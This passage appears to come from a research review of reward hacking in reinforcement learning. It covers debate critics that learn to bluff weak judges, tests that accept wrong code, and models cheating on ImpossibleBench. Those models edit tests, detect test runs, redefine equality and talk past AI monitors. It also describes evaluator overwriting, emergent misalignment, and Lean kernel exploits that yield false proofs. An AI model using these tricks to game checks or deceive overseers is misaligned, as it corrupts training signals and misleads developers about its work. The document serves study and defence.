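Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticize solutions to maths problems, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the proposer could answer the first criticism, but the critic spoke last.

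The proposer became more accurate, and its final accuracy fell between that of a version trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. But after about 50 training steps, the judge became much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it often began by agreeing that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model, deteriorated more slowly.

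Accuracy can still rise under such a judge if the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often than right ones. Wells and colleagues interpret the results cautiously because they ran each version only once and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline.

They blame two features of their debate. The critic always gains from a rejection and never from being honest, and it has the last word. DeepMind's main version had both features too, so these features can't fully explain the difference.

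Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems it was given before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's model still had much to learn about solving problems and criticizing solutions.

This explanation fits the incentives, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to report and can increase its reward only by making some up. But difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, since DeepMind's critic also took over when it could write at length, and bluffed when the judge was weak. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues could write up to 768 tokens, several times DeepMind's longest word limit. Neither experiment varied difficulty and length separately, so we don't know how much each matters.

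### When a critic adds resistance

A critic makes an evaluator harder to fool when its claims lead the evaluator to check something. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give an example in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A judge working alone on a programming problem traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted an incorrect program. When a critic argued that the program failed on a star-shaped network, the judge worked through the argument, invented a test that neither debater had run, and rejected the program. The judge could confirm the failure itself, so it did not have to trust the critic.

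A critique model can help a weaker judge only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge can follow its argument. Elasky and colleagues report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat a single persuader only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Below that level, the judge would have little to go on except how convincing each side sounds, and the critic becomes another way to influence the judge.

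A critic that can recognize a correct solution may still fail to convince a judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using true answers, and kept the judge frozen. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. If a critic can persuade a judge with bold type and invented quotations, it will probably learn to do that before it learns to explain a subtle error.

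Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write and criticize summaries, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could detect. A critic that shares the generator's weights also improves as the generator does, whereas a fixed critic may fall behind. But like a judge related to the policy, a shared critic is likely to miss the generator's own misconceptions, leaving the evaluator to find those errors alone. A separate critic might catch some of them and would keep training for one role from interfering with the other, but it would need about twice the memory. Saunders and colleagues also found that even large models seemed to recognize flaws that they did not put into words, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models grew.

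Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. The DeepMind team acknowledges that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, with the critic not mentioning the worst flaws in the generator's solution. The rewards discourage this, because the critic loses whenever the judge accepts a solution. But a critic with a goal other than reward could still withhold those flaws, and the judge would see only a solution that appeared to have survived criticism.

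## Answer checkers and test suites

Persuasion can lead raters and AI judges to score a response wrongly, but it doesn't affect a verifier, because a verifier follows fixed rules. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form, and compares it with the key. Simple checkers compare text, while better ones allow a small numeric tolerance or use algebra software that recognizes 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The rest of the response, including any flattery or confident explanation, doesn't affect the score.

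A test suite for a program that identifies prime numbers might run it on 7 and require the result "true". The AI system that wrote the program is usually rewarded only if it passes every test. Proof checkers play a similar role in formal mathematics.

Programs can also score some of the work agents do. *Gaia2* compares each action that changes something in a simulated phone, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions. A program matches fixed details such as ID numbers, and a language model assesses only free text. In a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 per cent of the runs this checker accepted were correct, compared with 53 per cent for a language model judging alone.

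Answer checkers mostly err by being too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong maths answer but reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers. A policy can adapt to this strictness too. In one experiment, the policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

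Test suites more often accept wrong work, because a handful of tests can't cover every input. A policy can exploit a test suite if the tests miss part of the requirement, or if the policy can read or alter the tests. Only altering the tests counts as influence on the source, and the other two are blind spots.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tests that miss part of the requirement. They gave language models puzzles with descriptions of trains and the direction each one travels, and asked for a rule that explains which trains go east. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

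The verifier only checks whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. So it also accepts "train0 goes east", which repeats the example and would be useless for a new train.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and check the same answer again. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names, but the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer "train0 goes east" fails because the puzzle no longer contains a train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

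They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 1,000 puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts at high effort. With more reasoning, the model found more real rules and took more shortcuts. Across all models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles and only 40 from the easier half, which suggests that models resort to listing when they can't find the rule.

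Some answers phrased the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or that one, and so on." Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the model put its list in that form.

None of the models without verifiable-reward training took shortcuts, although the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Verifiable-reward training didn't always produce shortcuts. The open model OLMo-3 32B took none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13.

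A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. From about step 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off. The gap between the reward and the score ended at about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The renaming check therefore removed the incentive to use the shortcut, but it works only for this type of shortcut, and someone had to recognize the shortcut to design the check.

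### Weak tests that did little damage

Zhang (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the tasks' original tests (about three per task) in one version and from a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

Zhang then scored both versions on new tasks with the stronger tests. The models trained on strong tests led by only 0.20 percentage points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. During training, however, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong tests. A developer watching only the training score would have overestimated the model's progress.

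Some of the extra reward went to correct programs that the stronger tests had wrongly rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, and found that 47.6 per cent were incorrect. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits. In two other model families, 45 and 63 per cent of such programs were incorrect.

The policy had collected these rewards without learning to seek them out. The share of rewards that went to programs the stronger tests rejected was already at its long-run level when training began and didn't grow. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong results for most of the recurring errors that Zhang studied. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different, and a search for deliberate tricks found none. Zhang also ran two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth,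 though one of those experiments was too small to rule out a modest rise.

The train puzzles probably differ because their false positives have something in common. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle, whereas a program that mishandles an empty list on one task has little in common with a program that rounds incorrectly on another.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* supports this explanation with the planted errors described earlier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the exploitable feature, multiplied by how much that feature raised its chance of reward. When the verifier wrongly rewarded a feature only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. Listing has a large advantage on hard train puzzles, where honest attempts mostly fail.

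Zhang's result has a narrow scope. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on new tasks of the same kind, so there was little learning for the weak tests to impair. The models were also small and the tasks short. A more capable policy might find a trick that works on many test suites, such as recognizing when a test is running.

### How many wrong fixes real tests accept

Zhang's experiment followed up an audit in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan (2026) substantially revised that audit in November, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The revised audit covers SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug.

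For the revision, Rajan ran each successful patch and the correct fix to compare their behaviour. On 3 of the 14 SWE-bench tasks that had seemed exploitable, the attacker had passed only by reproducing the correct fix. Excluding those tasks lowered the exploit rate to 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks. A stronger attacker raised the rate to 57.8 per cent.

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. Both attackers saw part of the correct fix, which a policy in training normally wouldn't. Without seeing it, the stronger attacker had a rate of 32 per cent. A patch that behaves differently from the official fix may still be valid. With part of the fix visible, the stronger attacker's patches behaved differently from the official fix on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8 per cent of tasks.

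Rajan also examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent. It consisted of 5,016 solutions that had all passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of them, and 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the task. AI reviewers then examined the differences, and the first judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, though no person checked the reviewers' labels.

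One of the wrong fixes identified the tests by the state of their random-number generator and returned answers from a stored table. A policy could use this method on many tasks, unlike the ordinary mistakes in Zhang's experiment. In a newer Nvidia training dataset, AI reviewers judged 2.3 per cent of the sampled solutions wrong.

Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59 per cent of them rejected correct solutions.

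### Checkers that lean towards acceptance

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of faulty checker on one task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can work out exactly which features determined a decision. The researchers could therefore compute every explanation's true score while training the model on a faulty checker's score.

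One faulty checker tested only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to add them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered.

The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The results after 150 steps are below, with two figures where the researchers ran the checker twice.

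| Checker used in training | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| AI judge | 0.87 |
| 5% random error per feature | 0.82 |
| 15% random error per feature | 0.68, 0.65 |
| 30% random error per feature | 0.64 |
| Only the decision has to be right | 0.71 |
| Cited features have to be sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.69 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies hack optimistic checkers, which give scores above the true ones, while random noise only dilutes learning. But with random errors at a rate of 15 per cent, their model ended below its starting point, about as low as with the checker that encouraged padding. The errors applied to each feature separately, so about 80 per cent of explanations were affected by at least one.

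However, noise was easier to notice because the noisy checker's scores fell along with true quality, whereas the padding checker gave a nearly perfect 0.94 in the run that ended at 0.67. Noise also did less damage relative to how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations. By that measure, optimistic checkers were about 2.3 times as harmful as pessimistic ones.

The checker that looked only at the decision failed in another way. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every answer earned full reward. On 137 of the 150 steps, the answers in each group had equal scores and the policy learned nothing.

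The researchers repeated the padding experiment in ten runs with different models and settings. In all ten, true quality ended lower than with the exact checker, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. They could not explain why the original gap was so much larger.

The AI judge did no measurable harm, but its role was very limited. It identified which features an explanation cited, and an exact calculation produced the score. Its errors lowered scores slightly on average and rarely changed which explanation ranked higher. This fits the evidence from maths that judges are more robust when their task is narrow. The result comes from a single run, and it provides little evidence about judges that decide for themselves whether an answer is good.

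Test scores can rise even when the rewards are inaccurate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. The cause is disputed, but the test may have been in Qwen's training data. Qwen could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60 per cent of their text. Experiments that use only Qwen models may therefore make bad verifiers look safer than they are.

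### Tests that the policy can read

A coding agent often has access to the tests it must pass, so it can write code that passes them without meeting the requirement. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models do this. It is a set of programming tasks with tests that only code violating the requirement can pass.

The researchers took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with *k* equal to 3, the correct count is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions if the tests conflicted with them, so any model that passed had cheated.

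On versions of SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. On shorter programming problems with the same kind of change, it cheated 2.9 per cent of the time. The models cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it.
- They wrote code that recognized a test and returned the value it wanted.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, so that it could give different answers to the same question.
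- They redefined "equals", so that a comparison with the wrong value came out true.

The last three methods leave the test files untouched, so making the tests read-only stopped only the editing. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved honestly.

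Instructions made a large difference on the shorter problems. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of problems whose tests contradicted each other. When the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests, the rate fell to 1 per cent. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a strict prompt reduced cheating only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the model give up and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9 per cent, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

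AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a model wrote code to satisfy a faulty test, and the monitor accepted its explanation that the code preserved compatibility with older versions. Using an AI monitor to protect a test suite therefore makes the evaluation open to persuasion again.

The experiment tested models after training, so it doesn't show what taught them to cheat. The models also cheated more often than they would in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Hidden tests give less protection during training than these results suggest, because a model in training still receives a score for each attempt and can learn by trial and error which shortcuts pass.

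### Tests and graders that the policy can alter

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that can overwrite the tests that score them. According to Gupta and Joshi, only two of eight models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Examples of hacking in earlier training data made the outcome worse. Six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the earlier data by true rather than apparent success removed the inherited hacking. The hacking carried over to other programming problems, including harder ones from LeetCode, although the models hacked those less often.

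A policy may attack its evaluator again after failing. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and the policy temporarily stopped making them. It later succeeded, most readily when honest work rarely earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9 per cent of the time and solving only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about hacking strategies and then trained it in coding environments that the company had used for real models. The model learned to hack the environments and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. If this happens in ordinary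 training, a faulty test suite could lead to broader misbehavior as well as bad code.

A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that it could hack. Its cheating rate on the short ImpossibleBench problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. In a separate test of agents' behaviour, the model took harmful actions only slightly more often, and extreme misbehaviour in unrelated conversations stayed near zero. This doesn't refute the older result, because the two studies used different models and training methods, but it suggests that learning to hack doesn't always lead to broader misbehaviour.

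Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether training a model not to cheat would keep it from later learning to hack. They first trained copies of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to hack the coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution in conversation. They hacked about half as often as the ordinary model on simple text tasks, but AI monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks on SWE-bench tasks. The researchers suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may have contributed to incidents such as OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

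Developers can close this route by running the grader where the policy cannot write to it. Limited evidence suggests that such measures help. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one set of agent tasks, better-protected graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering the genuine success rate.

### Finding faults before training

Because a verifier is a program, developers can test it before training a policy on its scores. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, a standard software method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray generated faulty answers and gave them to two checkers, one loose and one strict. Any answer that only the loose checker accepts may reveal a loophole.

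A loose maths checker took the first number it found as the final answer and accepted 83 per cent of the wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23 per cent, and a tighter numeric comparison cut it to zero. For code, the loose checker accepted programs that just printed the expected result. Checking the returned value and adding hidden tests cut the false-positive rate from 55 per cent to zero. Ray planted these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are in practice.

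A crude search that could not see the loose checkers' code found a wrong but rewarded response within two attempts in 94 of 100 maths trials. It chose from a ready-made pool of responses, so a real policy might take much longer.

Other audits try to predict where false positives will appear in training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of these rewards. But the audit predicts only where false positives will occur, and in Zhang's own experiment they did little damage.

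Arunkumar and colleagues' audit comes closer to predicting the damage. They give a checker pairs of explanations whose true scores are known and count how often it scores the worse one higher. They also measure whether its scores are too high or too low on average. The checker that encouraged padding favoured the worse explanation 21 per cent of the time and gave scores that were too high on average. These measures predicted the type of failure in later runs, but not its severity.

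Repairing a faulty test suite can be harder than finding the fault. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but of the tests that ran properly, 62 per cent rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then assessed whether the tests blocked the patches they targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. Rajan therefore recommends running every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch. This method produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches identified in the SWE-agent-LM data.

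Professional maintenance does not remove every exploitable test. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks for its second version. Rajan's attacker then found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Attacks also miss some faults. An AI agent that Rajan told to look for shortcuts failed on all 61 science tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs of 40 such tasks, for example by rescaling numbers or deleting values, and 5 of the graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced every location in the table with an error value.

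## Proof checkers

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a test suite, and a proof checker can mechanically confirm that the proof is valid. Much recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Someone states a theorem in Lean, and a person or an AI system writes a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. A developer can use the result as a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

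A well-known false proof shows why persuasion doesn't work on a kernel. Let a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factorizes as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2 = 1.

The mistake is cancelling a − b, which is zero. A hurried rater might miss it, especially if the text describes the step as routine. Lean's cancellation rule requires a separate proof that the cancelled quantity isn't zero, and no such proof exists here. Confident comments from the policy don't affect the result, because Lean removes comments before the kernel checks the proof.

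Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. In 2026, several invalid proofs got past the checker, which Kleppmann had thought virtually impossible.

### What a user of Lean must still trust

A Lean proof is also a program. It can contain tactics, pieces of code that search for proof steps, and this code can do anything on the computer that runs it. A policy could therefore try to alter the scoring system instead of proving the theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classifies AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious and recommends four checks, each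 stricter than the last.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Catches unfinished steps and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Catches gaps and extra assumptions in earlier results that the proof uses |
| Replay of the stored proof | Catches code that adds theorems without the kernel's approval |
| Comparator | Catches a changed statement and confines hostile code |

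An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which its developers consider harmless. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and the gap then appears as an extra axiom in the list of those the proof depends on. If a proof depends on an axiom that its author added, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

The strictest check uses a separate tool that the organization behind Lean built to judge language models' proofs in maths competitions. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the developer first writes the theorem in a file that the policy can't change. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then checks that the theorem and every definition in its statement match the developer's file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts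 it.

Comparing the definitions matters because Lean lets users change notation. A submission could redefine the plus sign so that "1 + 0 = 0" is true, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Lean user Jason Rute asked for a tool with no known exploits of this kind. He was willing for it to reject some valid proofs as long as it never accepted an invalid one. According to a later thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), James Hanson found tricks that worked on SafeVerify, a similar tool, but not on Comparator.

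Someone who uses Comparator must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the statement in the developer's file. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware.

### The kernel faults of July 2026

A kernel is small, but it can have bugs like any other program. The worst kind lets someone prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction in Lean's logic, so one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem.

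On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault of this kind that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the fault added little to what attackers could do. Comparator was unaffected because it keeps submitted code away from the kernel.

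The second fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked "sorry", but Lean accepted it only because the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition.

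skybrian quotes the Lean team's postmortem in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The team pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day. The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. An ordinary proof could not have triggered it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the part that the kernel skipped. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to write code that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

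Comparator failed this time too, because the export preserved the faulty definition and Comparator sent it to the same kernel that had accepted it before. Lean's developers recommend a further check with nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version with an unrelated bug also accepted Kumar's proof.

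Lean's kernel did not check one expression in the proof, so that expression could contain anything, including something that exploited the bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that other bugs in external checkers could be combined with the kernel bug in the same way. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so users with an up-to-date copy were protected.

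Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested the discoveries came close together because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the faults repaired in the August release, including another that could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a further fault that remained in that release. The kernel used a shortcut to compare expressions, and in rare cases the result depended on a numerical coincidence. A carefully built proof could exploit this to establish a contradiction. The official kernel repeated the error when run on the exported proof, but nanoda and other kernels that computed the affected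 step independently rejected the proof. Lean's developers have since replaced the shortcut.

However, training can reinforce a trick only after the policy has produced it, and these faults required intricate constructions that a policy is very unlikely to write by chance. A policy that can deliberately search for software bugs is more worrying, and the July discoveries show that current models can at least help people do this. Those people published what they found, but a policy that earned reward by exploiting a fault would have no incentive to report it.

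### When compiled code disagrees with the logic

The September case involved a problem in one of Lean's functions for handling text, not in the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how a few lines could appear to prove a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to settle.

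Lean can settle some statements by calculation. For example, its "decide" command proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and fails on the claim that 1 ≠ 1. Lean normally calculates from the logical definitions, but a proof's author can have it run compiled code for speed, and the kernel then accepts the result without checking it.

Trail of Bits found that the logical definition and the compiled code gave different results when extracting a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position. The logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

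The theorem's list of axioms contained an extra entry, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's editor still showed its usual tick marks beside the theorem, and a developer who rewarded any file that Lean built without errors would have rewarded this one. Comparator would reject the proof if the developer permitted only the three standard axioms.

The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report. Fixing the mismatch between the logic and the compiled code took five days.

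### Running several kernels

Comparator can run nanoda alongside Lean's own kernel and require a proof to pass both. The user then needs only one of the two kernels to be correct. The Collatz "disproof" passed both, but it needed a different bug in each kernel, and the two bugs had to work in a single proof. A policy that has learned to exploit one kernel would have to find such a pair, and fixing either bug would stop the exploit.

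A second kernel helps less if it follows the first one's design, even if it is written in a different programming language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that this checker is derived from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the Collatz fault, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's handling of those definitions.

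Users now have many kernels to choose from. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, listed 36 in late November 2026, although some are variants of one another. Fifteen, including nanoda, Carneiro's kernel and the official one, rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs. Some of those proofs exploited earlier versions of kernels, so the result is reassuring about known faults, but it can't show how many faults remain undiscovered.

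An extra check also takes little time compared with writing a difficult proof. The Arena measures how long each kernel takes to check Mathlib, a very large Lean library of mathematics. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest kernel took about one minute.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Comparator's documentation gives an example involving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. In it, a developer wants an AI system to determine whether the hypothesis is true. The developer leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does, expecting the system to fill in "true" or "false" and prove the result.

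The system can instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis". It then only has to prove that the hypothesis is true if and only if the hypothesis is true, which takes one step. The proof is valid and uses no extra axioms, so every kernel should accept it. Lean's developers therefore tell users to have another verifier, possibly a person, check every answer of this kind.

A statement can also be too easy to prove because its assumptions contradict each other. Any claim about "every whole number larger than 5 and smaller than 3" is true, because there are no such numbers. A contradiction like this may not be obvious when it is buried in pages of definitions.

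Programs have the same problem. In Dafny, a language for writing programs along with proofs about them, the author states the conditions a program's result must satisfy. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about such a proof: whether the verifier accepts it, whether it refers to the requirements, and whether those requirements capture what the user wanted. The paper proposes an automatic check for the second question, which requires the stated conditions to mention at least one definition from a separate file of requirements. But if that file defines "correct" as a condition that is always true, a useless program passes both the verifier and the check.

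Incorrect formal statements are a bigger weakness in proof checking than kernel faults. Developers can fix a kernel fault once for all users, and a second kernel may expose the fault before they fix it. But each new theorem or program needs its own formal statement, and additional kernels cannot detect an incorrect statement.

The risk from a misstated theorem depends on who writes the formal statement. If the developer writes it and the policy can't change it, the checker won't detect a misstatement. The policy may then find an unexpectedly easy proof, but it can't make the next problem easier. If the policy translates an informal request into a formal statement and then proves it, the policy chooses what it has to prove. Training could then favour statements that are easy to prove over those that say what the user meant. The developer would need a person or an AI judge to compare each formal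 statement with the request, and the policy could influence that comparison by persuading whoever makes it.

Software developers already work this way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 sets of proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their formal verification company, Runtime Verification, benefits from demand for this expertise, but the Riemann example supports their argument.

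### How much formal proofs now cover

Until recently, writing a formal proof took so much expert labour that few results had one. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a project in 2024 to write the proof in Lean, and expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, did this in 11 days with little human direction. The Lean proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

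No person could realistically check all those lines, and nobody needs to, because the kernel does. A reader only has to confirm that the final statement is right, which is fairly easy here because the theorem fits in a sentence.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to Scientific American, the proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) discussion, one contributor thought it hopeless for people to put the proof into Lean but a good challenge for AI. Readers also have more to check in the formal statement than in Fermat's, because the classification statement depends on definitions of all the groups it covers.

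Formal proofs are also reaching everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

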